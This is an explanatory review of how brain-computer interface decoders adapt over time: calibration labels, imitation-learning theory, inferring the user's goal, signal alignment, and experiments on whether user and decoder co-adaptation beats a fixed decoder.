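EEG interfaces usually distinguish between a few mental states, so the intention label is a category instead of a velocity. In the 2000s, Carmen Vidaurre and colleagues began developing classifiers that update during use. *Post-Adaptation Effects in a Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface Online Coadaptive Paradigm* (Cunha, Perdikis and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed example with 20 able-bodied beginners.

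The participants played a game in which they imagined squeezing a lemon whenever a cartoon ghost appeared and relaxed when it disappeared. If the system detected imagined movement for two seconds without a break, a hammer hit the ghost. The classifier received nine numbers, the strength of three frequency bands at three places over the motor cortex. It used linear discriminant analysis, which computes the average of these numbers during imagined movement, m₁, and during rest, m₀, and sets the weights to

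w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where S describes how the numbers vary together within each state. A weighted sum of new signals then gives the probability that the person is imagining the movement.

For the first ten trials, the game played itself with a preset accuracy of 75% while the computer collected data. After that, the participants were in control, and the computer refitted the classifier every ten trials using at most the last 80. It labeled the data as imagined movement when the ghost was visible, assuming that the person was following the game's instructions. To limit mistakes, it used only the period from one to four seconds after the ghost appeared, since people might react late or be unable to keep up the imagery for the full seven seconds.

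Fifteen of the 20 participants performed better than chance. After about 30 minutes, the researchers stopped updating the classifier, and accuracy did not change significantly over the remaining 20 minutes. This is reassuring for devices that have no cues, and therefore no labels, after calibration. But everyone started with the adaptive classifier, so the experiment does not show how much the updates helped.

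### Decoder training as imitation learning

Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2015), in *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning*, showed that these methods are all versions of imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert that can supply a good action for any situation. In a BCI, the program is the decoder, the situation is the neural signals and the cursor's current state, and the action is the next movement. The expert's action is the movement the user is assumed to intend, which is worked out from the known target, whereas the decoder has to choose a movement without knowing the target.

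The theory gives another reason to collect data in closed loop. A decoder trained only on perfect movements has no examples of what the user does when the cursor has drifted off course, and its own errors will soon put the cursor there. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Merel and colleagues adapted, lets the current decoder move the cursor, records what the expert would have done in each situation, adds these examples to a growing dataset and retrains. To help at the start, the computer can blend the expert's movement with the decoder's:

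y = βx̂ + (1 − β)Du

Assistance spares the user some frustration and keeps the cursor in places that matter for the task. Researchers reduce the level of assistance, β, to zero as the decoder improves.

Merel and colleagues measure each update rule by its regret. After K reaches, regret is the total error of the decoders the user had, minus the total error of the best single decoder chosen in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average excess error per reach shrinks towards zero.

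| Update rule | How it makes the new decoder | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Takes one step from the old decoder, using the latest reach | √K |
| Moving average, as in SmoothBatch | Averages the old decoder with a fit to recent data | K |
| Follow the leader | Refits to all the data collected so far | log K |

Ignoring constant factors, the average regret after 100 reaches is 10% for gradient descent (√100/100) and about 5% for follow the leader. The moving average has no such guarantee because it keeps discarding old data, which leaves some estimation error.

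The main theorem extends these bounds to closed-loop control. At least one of the decoders produced during training will have an expected error no greater than the sum of the best available decoder's error, a term for the assistance, and the average regret. The bound applies to the situations that this decoder itself creates, which are the ones a user will experience.

In simulations with ten neurons and a cursor in three dimensions, gradient descent and follow the leader levelled off in fewer than ten reaches. The moving average did worst. Merel and colleagues also simulated a monkey's arm with 26 joint angles and 75 neurons. Many combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place, so "straight at the target" has no clear meaning for an arm. Instead, the label was the output of a program that calculates an efficient movement for the whole arm. Control of the shoulder and elbow improved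 quickly, while the fingers took longer because the task used them less.

The guarantees assume that the user's encoder stays the same, since regret compares every decoder with one fixed ideal. As a person learns, that ideal changes, and forgetting old data may become an advantage for the moving average. The results in the table also assume a linear decoder and a bounded squared error.

The theorem measures error against the labels. In the main simulations, the same program generated both the simulated user's intentions and the labels, so the labels were correct by design, but a real user's intentions may differ from them.

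### What happens when the label is wrong

Some errors in labeling the user's intention do little harm. If the intention always differs from the label by the same rotation, the decoder learns to undo the rotation and the cursor moves as it should. Random differences are also tolerable. When Merel and colleagues added random intentions as large as the assumed ones, performance fell gradually.

Errors that depend on the situation are more serious. Merel and colleagues described this case without simulating it and doubted that such errors would arise from one moment to the next, but an obstacle is enough to produce them.

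Suppose signal 1 carries the user's attempt to move right and signal 2 the attempt to move up, without noise. The correct decoder outputs the two signals unchanged. During calibration, the user attempts to move straight up at ten time steps, so the signals are u = (0, 1) each time. At eight of them the target is directly above, and the label (0, 1) is correct. At the other two the target is to the right, behind a barrier, and the user is going up to get around the barrier. These two steps get the label (1, 0) because the system labels every step as if the user were moving straight to the target.

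If the system labels all the purely rightward attempts correctly, least squares sets the weights of signal 2 to the average of its ten labels, (0.2, 0.8). When the user next tries to move straight up, the cursor goes 14° to the right of vertical at 82% of the intended speed. The user can cancel the error by attempting to move slightly left and harder upwards, with u = (−0.25, 1.25), but must do this every time. If the barriers had blocked targets on the left and right equally often, the sideways errors would have cancelled, and the cursor would have moved straight up, but 20% too slowly.

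If a user hesitates more before moving in one direction, the fitted decoder can drift in that direction. Suppose a cursor moves only left or right, the decoder is y = Du + b, and the training labels always point toward the target at speed 1. For targets on the left, the user moves without delay, giving ten time steps with u = −1 and label −1. For targets on the right, the user first pauses to decide, giving two steps with u = 0 and eight with u = 1, all labeled 1. The best fit is D = 1.01 and b = 0.10, so the cursor drifts right at a tenth of full speed whenever the user rests. With equal pauses on both sides, b would be 0.

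ReFIT's label is less vulnerable to pauses because it keeps the cursor's actual speed, so a motionless cursor gets a label of zero. But if noise makes the cursor wander while the user is undecided, the rule labels the wandering as intended movement towards the target. Feedback delays can also make the label differ from the user's intention. A user who sees the cursor a fraction of a second late may still be pushing right just after it has crossed the target, when the label already points left. Gilja and colleagues assumed that the monkey's belief about the cursor's position was exact, but acknowledged that it was not.

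In a ReFIT experiment, one monkey had to steer around a barrier using a decoder trained only on unobstructed movements. The monkey succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 77% when it used its arm, and could not do the task at all with the ordinary Kalman filter. The assumption of a straight path therefore has to hold only while the system is collecting labelled data. Once the decoder stops changing, the user can take detours.

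A system that keeps learning during everyday use will train on the user's detours, pauses and changes of mind. Better models of the user can help. *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* tested one with a monkey over 89 days, inferring the animal's intentions from a model of how a person or animal uses feedback to correct a movement. Such a model could plan a path around a barrier if it had the barrier's position. Merel and colleagues suggest combining unreliable labels with a reward signal given whenever the user reaches a target. Both approaches still require the system to know which target the user wanted.

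## How does a decoder adapt when nobody tells it the goal?

When a person answers email with a decoder-controlled cursor, the computer has no record of where they want to move it. The signals still drift, so the decoder needs a substitute for the known targets of a calibration session. One option is to infer the goal afterwards from what the user did. Another is to transform new signals to resemble old ones, so that the old decoder still fits. A more radical proposal ignores individual goals and scores the whole interface by the pattern of commands the user gives it.

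### Working out the goal afterwards

A click is the simplest evidence of a goal. Beata Jarosiewicz and colleagues used it in 2015 in a method called retrospective target inference. After the user selects something, the method assumes that the user had been heading there. It labels the signals from just before the selection with velocities pointing at the selected item, then refits the decoder as in ordinary calibration. Wilson and colleagues cite a participant who kept stable cursor control for 30 days with this method.

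The label has to contain information that the decoder's output lacks. If the system used the decoder's own output as the label, x̂ = Du, refitting would change nothing, because the error x̂ − Du would always be zero. A click adds information because it marks a place on the screen that the user accepted.

People click rarely while they read or hover over a menu. Wilson and colleagues therefore developed probabilistic retrospective inference of targets (PRI-T), which also uses the cursor's path. A cursor that moves steadily towards a corner suggests a target there, even if the user never clicks. PRI-T relies on a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which something unobserved changes over time and influences what the system can observe. Here the unobserved part is the target, which could be at any point of a 20 × 20 grid on the screen. The method has four steps:

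1. It records the cursor's position and the decoder's velocity at each moment.
2. It finds the sequence of targets that best explains the whole recording.
3. It calculates how probable each target was at each moment, which gives a confidence w for each label.
4. It refits the decoder, giving more weight to the moments it is confident about.

With a linear decoder, step 4 can be the least-squares formula from calibration, with every term in its two sums multiplied by w.

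Wilson and colleagues tried both methods on recordings of T11 writing emails, browsing the web and reading e-books. They trained decoders on these recordings and tested them on separate blocks with known targets. PRI-T generally did better with less than about 20 minutes of data. More data brought it closer to a decoder trained on the known targets, but a gap remained. T11 did not steer with any of these decoders, so the test shows how good the labels were but not how well he could have controlled the cursor.

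Written text offers another source of labels, because most sequences of letters are not words. Chaofei Fan and colleagues used this in 2023 in continual online recalibration with pseudo-labels (CORP). Their participant attempted to write by hand, and the decoder turned the neural signals into text. A language model corrected the text, and the decoder trained on the signals with the corrected sentences as labels while the participant kept using the system. Accuracy stayed at about 94% over 403 days.

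Background recalibration now works outside the laboratory too. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used a speech implant independently every day for two years. The system recalibrated its decoder in the background, but its developers also improved the decoding algorithms, so the result does not show how much the recalibration contributed.

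### Labels that confirm the decoder's mistakes

An inferred label depends partly on the output of the decoder it helps train. If the decoder is wrong enough, the label will be wrong in the same direction, and training will strengthen the mistake.

Suppose eight targets surround the cursor, 45° apart. The system takes the target closest to the cursor's direction as the user's goal and refits the decoder to match. The decoder has drifted, so every movement comes out rotated by some angle. If the angle is 20°, the closest target is still the right one, and refitting removes the error. If the angle is 30°, the neighbouring target is closer, at only 15° away. The system then infers the wrong goal for every movement, and refitting increases the error to 45°. The next movements point exactly at the wrong target, so the system infers that goal with high confidence, and further refitting leaves the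 error in place.

A real user interferes with this cycle. Someone who sees the cursor heading for the wrong icon steers back, so the path bends towards the right one and the click lands there. Wilson and colleagues use this to explain why target inference recovered from errors of at least 70° in simulated closed-loop use, but failed with a badly wrong decoder on stored recordings, in which the user could not react to the decoder being tested. Inference can recover as long as the user can still reach the target eventually, because the user's corrections reveal the goal.

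When a decoder infers the goal from the user's reactions, those reactions become part of its training data. If the user is too tired to correct an error, or accepts a nearby option because reaching the right one is too much trouble, the resulting label marks the decoder's mistake as correct.

Text has a similar weakness. Suppose a user often writes to a friend called Mara, and the language model changes the name to Mary. Each time, the signals for the final a are labeled y, which makes the decoder more likely to misread that letter. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out, but the language model makes the same mistake whenever the name comes up. Unusual names and private vocabulary are therefore most at risk, unless the user can correct the text before the system trains on it.

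### Matching today's signals to earlier ones

Distribution alignment doesn't require guessing the goal. It looks for a transformation f that makes the distribution of today's signals u resemble the distribution from the day researchers fitted the decoder. The decoder stays the same but receives f(u) instead of u.

Factor analysis stabilisation, a well-known version, uses the neural manifold. The computer identifies the main patterns of joint activity on both days and records how strongly each channel contributes to each pattern in a table, E₁ for the earlier day and E₂ for today. It then finds the rotation Q that brings E₂ as close as possible to E₁. After this rotation, today's patterns should line up with the ones the old decoder was trained on. Another version, the adversarial domain adaptation network (ADAN), trains a neural network to do the matching, which allows transformations more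 complicated than a rotation.

Matching the overall distribution does not guarantee that each signal keeps its meaning. Suppose a user moves equally often in every direction, and two activity patterns carry the movement. A plot of one pattern's strength against the other's forms a ring. If drift turns the ring by 60°, it looks the same, but each point now stands for a different direction. Channels that have not drifted can reveal the correct rotation, but after a few weeks there may be too few of them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that this is why stabilisation failed on the days when T5's signals had changed most.

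A change in the user's activity can also look like drift. Suppose a signal is 1 when the user attempts to move up, −1 for down and 0 at rest. On an ordinary day, attempts to move up and down are equally common, so the average is 0. Today the user is scrolling through a long document by pushing the cursor against the bottom of the screen, so three quarters of the attempts are downward and the average is −0.5. A system that restores the average to 0 adds 0.5 to every signal, which moves the cursor up at half speed whenever the user rests.

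### Which errors build up

Wilson and colleagues compared the methods on pairs of T5's sessions, fitting a decoder to one session and recalibrating it for a later one. They used 239 pairs in which the signals had not changed too much for simple corrections to help. Updating each channel's average gave a median of 78% of the accuracy of a decoder refitted with known targets. Stabilisation, ADAN and PRI-T each gave 89–91%. Averaging the outputs of PRI-T and stabilisation gave 96%, so the two probably make partly different mistakes. Every method failed when the correct decoder weights had rotated by more than about 90° between sessions.

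Recalibrating every day is the obvious remedy, because each update then has to correct only a small change. Testing this with a person would have taken months, so the team simulated a user whose signals drifted for 60 days at the average rate seen in T5. On day 60, the simulated user took 9.57 seconds to reach a target with a decoder fitted only on day 0, and 1.54 seconds with one refitted daily to known targets.

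| Method | Recalibrated once, straight from day 0 | Recalibrated every day |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis stabilisation | 8.58 s | about 3 s |
| Retrospective target inference | 8.37 s | 1.78 s |
| PRI-T | 7.91 s | 1.50 s |

Daily updates helped every method, but some sessions with stabilisation remained uncontrollable. This is because daily alignment matches each day's signals to the previous day's, all the way back to day 0, and no step compares the result with what the user wants. If each step is off by a random angle of about 10°, the typical total error after K days is 10° × √K, or 55° after 30 days and 77° after 60.

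Target inference uses new evidence of the user's goals every day, so it can also remove old errors. Suppose each update adds the same random 10° but halves the existing error. The typical error then levels off at 10°/√(1 − 0.25), or about 11.5°, however long the user continues. In the simulations, the researchers let stabilisation run until its error reached 70°, then either continued it or switched to target inference for five days. Even with plenty of data, more stabilisation at best kept the error from growing, while both kinds of target inference brought it far below 70°.

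In the simulations, retrospective target inference worked poorly when the signals were very noisy, because the simulated user selected few targets and so produced few labels. PRI-T performed better because it also learned from movements that ended in no selection.

Wilson and colleagues then tested PRI-T with T5 for 28 days. They fitted a decoder with known targets on day 0 and gave the algorithm no target information after that. T5 alternated between the PRI-T decoder, a stabilised decoder and a fixed decoder with updated averages, and PRI-T was consistently the best of the three. On day 12, when T5's signals differed most from day 0, stabilisation did no better than the fixed decoder. By day 28 the signals had partly returned to their earlier state, and T5's average time per target with the fixed decoder had fallen from 6.83 seconds on day 14 to 3.61 seconds with the same weights.

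Real drift is therefore less regular than simulated drift, and the simulation may exaggerate how quickly a fixed decoder becomes useless. The team that ran these comparisons also developed PRI-T. They did not test daily chained stabilisation with T5, so the evidence that chained alignment accumulates errors comes from simulation. The evidence that target inference lasts a month comes from one person moving to targets on a screen.

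### Pretraining on unlabelled recordings

Neuralink has used a different kind of unlabelled data, the recordings from its trial participants' implants. By October 2026 participants had used their implants for more than 50,000 hours. By comparison, *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes a model pretrained on 2,000 hours of recordings. Neuralink trained networks on its recordings by self-supervised learning, in which a model learns regularities in data without labels. Antipov (2026) explains in *Рекорд мозга* that the model looked for stable patterns in thousands of hours from each participant and passed the decoder a steadier version of the signals.

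The main benefit so far is less calibration. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that participants had been spending an average of 55 minutes a week on it, usually in daily sessions of about ten minutes. Now some need about ten minutes a week. Some decoders worked well for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder calibrated about 20 months earlier.

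The method reduces the need for labels, but users still calibrate with known targets. Like alignment, it tries to give the decoder a stable input. Alignment compares two days, whereas this model is trained on years of one person's recordings, which cover many states of that person's signals. It should therefore be less likely to treat a day of scrolling as drift, though Neuralink's figures do not test this. Models trained on several participants' pooled data have not yet improved live control. Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, writes that Neuralink plans to continue with pooled data and wants to reduce calibration to a single step or none.

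Six Neuralink participants also set personal records for cursor control. One reached 11.32 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy in selecting targets, beating the previous company record of 10.39. Neuralink has also shown a cursor that jumps straight to the item the system predicts the user wants. The user no longer has to steer, but the jump leaves no path, so it removes the corrections that PRI-T uses to detect a wrong guess. A system that kept learning from such jumps would have to rely on whether the user accepted them.

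### Scoring the interface itself

All these methods start from a decoder that somebody once fitted with known goals. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) asked whether an interface could learn from scratch. The title refers to a thought experiment in which aliens send us signals because they want us to do something, and we know neither their language nor the task. They measure how much information passes between the user and the world through the interface, and search for the interface that maximises it.

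Let s be the current state of the world, such as the cursor's position, s′ the next state and x the user's command. The entropy H(x) measures in bits how unpredictable the commands are. Four equally common commands have an entropy of 2 bits, and a command that never varies has an entropy of 0. H(x|s) is the unpredictability that remains once we know the state. The mutual information I between two variables is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

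Information flows in two directions. The user sees the state and responds to it, which carries

I(s; x) = H(x) − H(x|s)

The command then affects what happens next, which carries

I(x; s′|s) = H(x|s) − H(x|s, s′)

In the sum, the H(x|s) terms cancel:

I(x; (s, s′)) = H(x) − H(x|s, s′)

The score is high when the user gives a wide variety of commands and each command can be worked out from the states before and after it.

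The second flow measures only whether the user can influence the world, and many bad interfaces allow that. On a keyboard with scrambled keys, each key still produces its own character. Reddy and colleagues add the first flow to capture whether the interface is also intuitive. They assume that people who understand an interface tend to give the same command in the same situation, while confused people give more erratic commands because they guess under time pressure or try one command after another to see what works. Predictable commands are therefore a sign of a good interface, and the system can measure how predictable they are without knowing the task.

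Maximising predictability alone would be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues describe an interface so frustrating that the user always gives the same command, whatever the state or the task. H(x|s) is then 0, the best possible value, although the user has given up. The term H(x) guards against this. A constant command has no entropy, so I(s; x) is 0 − 0 = 0, the lowest possible score.

The guard works, but the cancellation has another consequence that is easy to miss. Take a user with four commands, all equally common overall:

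| Situation | I(s; x) | I(x; s′ given s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each command has its own effect, and the state tells the user which to give | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each command has its own effect, but the user is confused and guesses | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The user guesses, and the commands have only two different effects | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The user always gives the same command | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When calculated exactly, the score does not distinguish a competent user from a confused one. The confused user, who guesses, scores lower in the first column but makes up the difference in the second, because random commands with visible effects also transmit information. The score does fall when an interface makes the user give up or ignores differences between commands.

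Reddy and colleagues estimate the score with a neural network that learns to tell real pairs of commands and state changes from mismatched ones. The network gets only 1,000 training steps so that users don't have to wait. Erratic commands are probably harder to match to their effects in so few steps, which would lower the estimate for a confusing interface. Experiments are therefore the main way to find out whether the score tracks good control.

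They first checked the score on existing data, 540,000 time steps from earlier studies in which people had used at least two interfaces for the same task. In one of the five tasks, people typed by looking at buttons, and in two others they used their gaze to make a simulated robotic arm flip a switch or reach for a bottle. The other two datasets came from Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, played with a keyboard. The score predicted performance in four of the five tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means that the score and the true results put the cases in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. Averaged over all participants, the interface with the highest score was also the best in every task. The score is a reasonable way to choose between interfaces for a group, but a much noisier measure of how well one person is doing.

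One of the Lunar Lander datasets at first gave a strong negative correlation. The assistant in that study prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so the commands said little about the spacecraft's next position, and the better interface got the lower score. But a player who has not crashed can still influence where the spacecraft lands. Reddy and colleagues therefore replaced the next state with the state Δ steps later:

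I(x; (s_t, s_{t+Δ}))

The correlation stayed negative for small values of Δ but became positive when Δ was 1,000 steps, the maximum length of a game. The bottle task used the same long horizon.

The correction makes sense, but Reddy and colleagues knew it was necessary because they could compare the score with the true results. A system in daily use has no true results to compare with, so someone has to decide beforehand whether a command is about the next moment or the end of the task. The wrong choice can give the worse interface a higher score. They call this the main limit on how general their method is.

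They then used the score to build an interface. Twelve people steered a cursor with a mouse, and the interface rotated the mouse's direction by an unknown angle. The algorithm tried an angle for ten attempts, estimated the score, and used all the scores so far to choose the next angle, for up to 300 attempts. It never received the target's position. Participants eventually reached the targets much faster than with random rotations, and in under 30 minutes most had gone from curved, wandering paths to nearly straight ones. Across users and angles, the score and true performance had a rank correlation of 0.87.

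The algorithm tended to settle on either no rotation or a full 180° inversion. An inverted mouse is awkward, but its rule is simple. One participant described imagining "the opposite" of the usual movement, and said that 90° was the hardest. Because the score doesn't include the effort of reversing every movement, an interface that people can learn to compensate for scores nearly as well as one that needs no compensation.

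The participants also got better at using each angle over their ten attempts with it, and they improved faster with the angles the algorithm chose than with random ones. With the algorithm's angles, they agreed more strongly that the system had improved over time (5.83 on a seven-point scale, against 3.33 for random angles). Their ratings of feeling in control rose only from 4.08 to 4.92, which could be due to chance.

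In a last experiment, Reddy played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The interface used eight weights to turn the distances from his thumb to his four fingertips into thrust. After 200 games he could usually avoid crashing and sometimes landed. The final interface could not fire the left thruster without also firing the main engine. He found he could compensate by alternating this combination with the right thruster, which brought the spacecraft down level.

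## Do two learners do better than one?

Reddy's last Lunar Lander experiment could not separate the improvement due to the interface from the improvement due to his own learning. Most demonstrations of co-adaptation have the same limitation.

### Four explanations for improvement

*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) lists four ways in which control can improve when both sides are free to change. The decoder may do all the adapting while the user learns too slowly to matter. The user may do all the learning. Both may change but do no better than if only one had. Or the two may together reach a level of control that neither could reach alone, which is synergy.

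Suppose a user hits 40% of targets on the first day. With made-up figures, the explanations predict these final scores:

| Explanation | Only the decoder can change | Only the user can change | Both can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the decoder matters | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Only the user matters | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Both change, with no extra benefit | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Synergy | 70% | 70% | 85% |

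An experiment in which both sides adapt fills in only the last column, where three of the four rows are identical. A final score of 85% would not prove synergy either, because the user might have reached 85% with a good fixed decoder.

The other columns are hard to fill in. Researchers can fix the decoder, but they cannot stop the user from learning. They can test a new decoder on old recordings, but the user in those recordings was not reacting to it. *Changes in cortical network connectivity with long-term brain-machine interface exposure* adds that most laboratories recalibrate from day to day because they lose and gain recorded neurons, so the decoder changes along with the neurons. How well a user scores when learning alone also depends on which decoder the researchers fix, and a poor one makes co-adaptation look better by comparison.

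### Monkeys that kept learning between updates

Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues (2014), in *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control*, tried to get both the monkey and the decoder to learn by adapting the decoder sparingly. Two monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to targets around it. The researchers first adapted the decoder with SmoothBatch or ReFIT, and stopped as soon as the monkey could reach the whole workspace, which left the monkey room to improve. Over the next one to two weeks, they updated the decoder only when performance dropped or the recorded neurons changed.

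The monkeys kept improving while the decoder was fixed, so changes to the decoder cannot explain all of the gain. They hit more targets, hit them faster and moved the cursor in straighter lines until their performance levelled off. The neurons' preferred directions also became more stable from day to day, as in Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys. A neuron was more likely to change its preferred direction if the initial decoder had assigned it the wrong one. By the end, most neurons showed a directional response before the signal to move, which suggests that the monkeys had learned to plan their cursor movements.

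For comparison, the team looked at sessions in which they had adapted a new decoder every day, often with different neurons. The monkeys hit many targets in these sessions too, but their movements did not improve over time, so practice alone was not enough. *Closed-loop decoder adaptation shapes neural plasticity for skillful neuroprosthetic control* (2015), a set of reading notes that shares the paper's title, cites the abrupt daily changes in both the decoder and the neurons as a reason for caution. The comparison shows that an unstable system holds back the user's learning, but not that occasional updates beat a decoder that never changes.

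A second experiment tested whether other activity in the motor cortex would disrupt the skill. The monkeys controlled the cursor while pressing a force sensor with the arm opposite the implant. Control was much worse at first, but it improved over the sessions, and by the last day of one series it was nearly as good as without pressing. Doing both tasks on the same day did not harm performance with the cursor alone. This matters for people who can still move parts of their body and would want to do so while using a BCI.

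Moorman (2015), in *Representation and control in closed-loop brain-machine interface systems*, concluded that decoder adaptation does not prevent stable neural maps from forming. She wrote that further work was needed to determine whether co-adaptation can outperform either learner alone. Dadarlat and colleagues describe skill developed with occasional decoder updates as similar to skill developed with a fixed decoder. In stable conditions, then, the monkeys' results fit the explanation in which monkey and decoder both change with no extra benefit. The updates' advantage was that they let the monkeys keep their skill when neurons dropped out of the recording.

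### Two pilots in a brain-controlled race

*The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues, 2018) describes how two men with tetraplegia were trained for the 2016 Cybathlon. Each pilot controlled a running avatar through 16 scalp electrodes by imagining movements of both hands or both feet. He had to make the avatar spin, jump or slide on coloured sections of the track and give no command on the others. A pilot with perfect control would finish in 54 seconds, a pilot who gave no commands in 162 seconds, and a pilot who gave only wrong commands in 240 seconds.

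The pilots trained at home over several months, and the team recalibrated each man's decoder only twice. After every session the team fitted new decoders to the latest data, simulated how they would have performed, and discarded most of them because they were no better than the one in use.

| | First four racing sessions | Last four racing sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Race time, pilot P1 | 139.2 s | 116.5 s |
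| Race time, pilot P2 | 145.9 s | 117.9 s |
| Correct commands, P1 | 53.8% | 93.8% |
| Correct commands, P2 | 81.9% | 96.8% |

Perdikis and colleagues argue that scores like these cannot show that a user has learned, because a recalibrated decoder, different settings or a better mental strategy could also raise them. So they measured how far apart the brain signals for the two imagined movements were, relative to the variation within each. This separation grew gradually in both men, which fits practice better than the sudden discovery of a new strategy, and it kept growing after the last recalibration.

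The design of the game also changed. The pilots had two imagined movements but needed three commands. In an early version, the avatar slid if the pilot gave no command for a while. Later, partly at P1's suggestion, it slid when the pilot gave two different commands in quick succession. P1's median time on the sliding sections fell from 12.4 to 5.1 seconds. His last ten races with the old rule averaged 130.1 seconds and his first ten with the new rule averaged 112.4, during a period when he was switching between the two. This 18-second difference is most of the 23 seconds he cut from his race time over the whole training, so much of his improvement may have come from better game controls. The separation between his brain signals also rose significantly only under the new rule, which suggests that a well-designed task helps people learn.

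P2 won the gold medal in 125 seconds. P1 set the competition record of 90 seconds in the qualifying round but needed 190 in the final, where the signal for his imagined hand movements disappeared. Perdikis and colleagues credit the team's success to training both the user and the decoder. Six of the ten rival teams answered their questionnaire, and none of those six had invested much in the user's learning. But the teams had different pilots, the study had no control group, and the decoder was fixed for most of the training. The results are good evidence that people can keep learning once they have a well-calibrated decoder, but the study did not test whether a user and decoder learning together do better than either learning alone.

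### Seven months without recalibration

Natraj, Seko and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling representational plasticity of simple imagined movements across days*, used electrocorticography, which records signals from the surface of the brain. Marks reported on the study's main demonstration in *AI-Powered Brain Implant Lets Paralyzed Man Control Robotic Arm*. The preprint, *Flexible regulation of representations on a drifting manifold*, describes how the signals for a set of simple imagined movements shifted together from day to day, while the differences between them stayed much the same. During BCI control, the participant also made the signals easier to tell apart, mainly by changing how much they varied. This ability grew with practice and appeared only when he was using the BCI.

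Suppose a signal averages 1 when a person imagines closing the hand and 3 when they imagine opening it, and the decoder separates the two at 2. If each attempt can land up to 0.8 from its average, the decoder starts to make mistakes once both averages drift by more than 0.2. If practice reduces the variation to 0.4, the decoder tolerates a shift of 0.6, so the user's learning makes a fixed decoder last longer.

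Natraj and colleagues sampled the signals across days to account for the drift, and the participant made his signals clearer. He controlled a robotic arm and hand for more than seven months without recalibration, but the result does not show how long the decoder would have lasted without either contribution.

### Separating the learners in recorded data

Wimpff, Aristimunha and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Strategies for Continual Online EEG Motor Imagery Decoding*, analyzed recordings from 61 people who had each completed 7 to 11 sessions. The participants had used a conventional decoder to steer a cursor, imagining movements of one hand to go left or right, imagining movements of both hands to go up, and resting to go down. Wimpff and colleagues replayed the recordings through a neural network as if it were running live. They first trained the network on other people's data, then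 fine-tuned it before each session on that person's earlier sessions.

Accuracy rose over the sessions even with decoders that the researchers did not fine-tune, so the participants must have been producing clearer signals. Fine-tuning added a further gain, and its size depended on how much of the person's history the network kept:

| Fine-tuning before each session | Left/right | Up/down |
|---|---|---|
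| None | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| Last session only, starting again from the general network | 75.1% | 77.1% |
| Last session only, continuing from the person's latest network | 76.9% | 79.1% |
| All earlier sessions, starting again from the general network | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| All earlier sessions, continuing from the person's latest network | 78.8% | 79.8% |

All these versions also adjusted continuously to shifts in the incoming signals, without using labels. When the researchers turned off this adjustment in the general network, accuracy fell to 57.9% and 59.9%. Correcting for drift therefore added about 15 percentage points, and fine-tuning to the person added about 5.

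In the up/down task, fine-tuning on only the last three or four sessions gave 80.0%, more than fine-tuning on all of them. The difference is tiny, but Wimpff and colleagues suggest it arose because participants learned more in this task, so their oldest recordings no longer resembled their current signals.

Both learners contributed in this study, but the participants had learned to control the cursor through the conventional decoder and never saw one that the network controlled. Wimpff and colleagues expect larger gains in live use, when people could adjust to the network. But a network that changed before every session might make learning harder, as a new decoder each day did for Orsborn's monkeys.

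### Feedback during calibration

Muscle-controlled prostheses allow faster experiments because volunteers need no implant and produce strong signals. *Simultaneous Three-Degrees-of-Freedom Prosthetic Control* (Igual and Igual, 2024) tested ten able-bodied people and three with limb deficiencies. An armband with eight sensors recorded their forearm muscle activity, and a linear decoder turned it into the position and size of an object on a screen. Wrist movements controlled position, and opening or closing the hand controlled size.

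Each participant trained the decoder in three ways:

- Base training: they made one movement at a time and did not see the decoder's output.
- Open-loop training: they also practised combined movements, still without seeing the output.
- Closed-loop training: they practised the combined movements while watching the output, so they could adjust their muscles as the decoder learned.

They then had 20 seconds to match each of 27 targets. Eight of the targets required all three movements at once. The average success rate on those eight was 53% after base training and 65% after closed-loop training, a gain of about one target per person.

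In the able-bodied group, closed-loop training was significantly better than base training on all three performance measures for these targets. Open-loop training was better than base training only in how directly people reached the target. Igual and Igual conclude that combined movements and feedback help only when used together. But they did not test feedback with single movements, and they report no significant difference between closed-loop and open-loop training. The results favour letting the user watch while the decoder learns, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from watching.

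How the system coordinates the two learners may also matter. *A Human-Machine Joint Learning Framework to Boost Endogenous BCI Training* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of co-adaptation in 18 healthy people who imagined movements. In the usual kind, the person and the decoder took turns learning. In the new kind, the system told the person after each attempt to "copy" it if the decoder had found the signal easy to classify, and otherwise to try something "new". The decoder also gave the easy signals more weight when it updated. Accuracy was 74.5% with the new method and 69.1% with the usual one.

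Wang and colleagues model the person as moving between good and poor signals. If p is the chance that a good signal follows a good one, and q the chance that a poor signal follows a poor one, the long-run share of good signals is

(1 − q) / (2 − p − q)

When p and q are both 0.6, half the signals are good. If the instructions raise p to 0.8 and lower q to 0.4, the share rises to 75%. But the user and the decoder adapted in both groups of sessions, so the experiment can't show whether two learners do better than one. Also, a signal counts as good only if it suits the current decoder, which may not be the best one for that person.

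### Why the best fixed decoder is hard to beat

None of these experiments compared co-adaptation with the best possible fixed decoder. Merel and colleagues show mathematically that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation would perform no better than that decoder.

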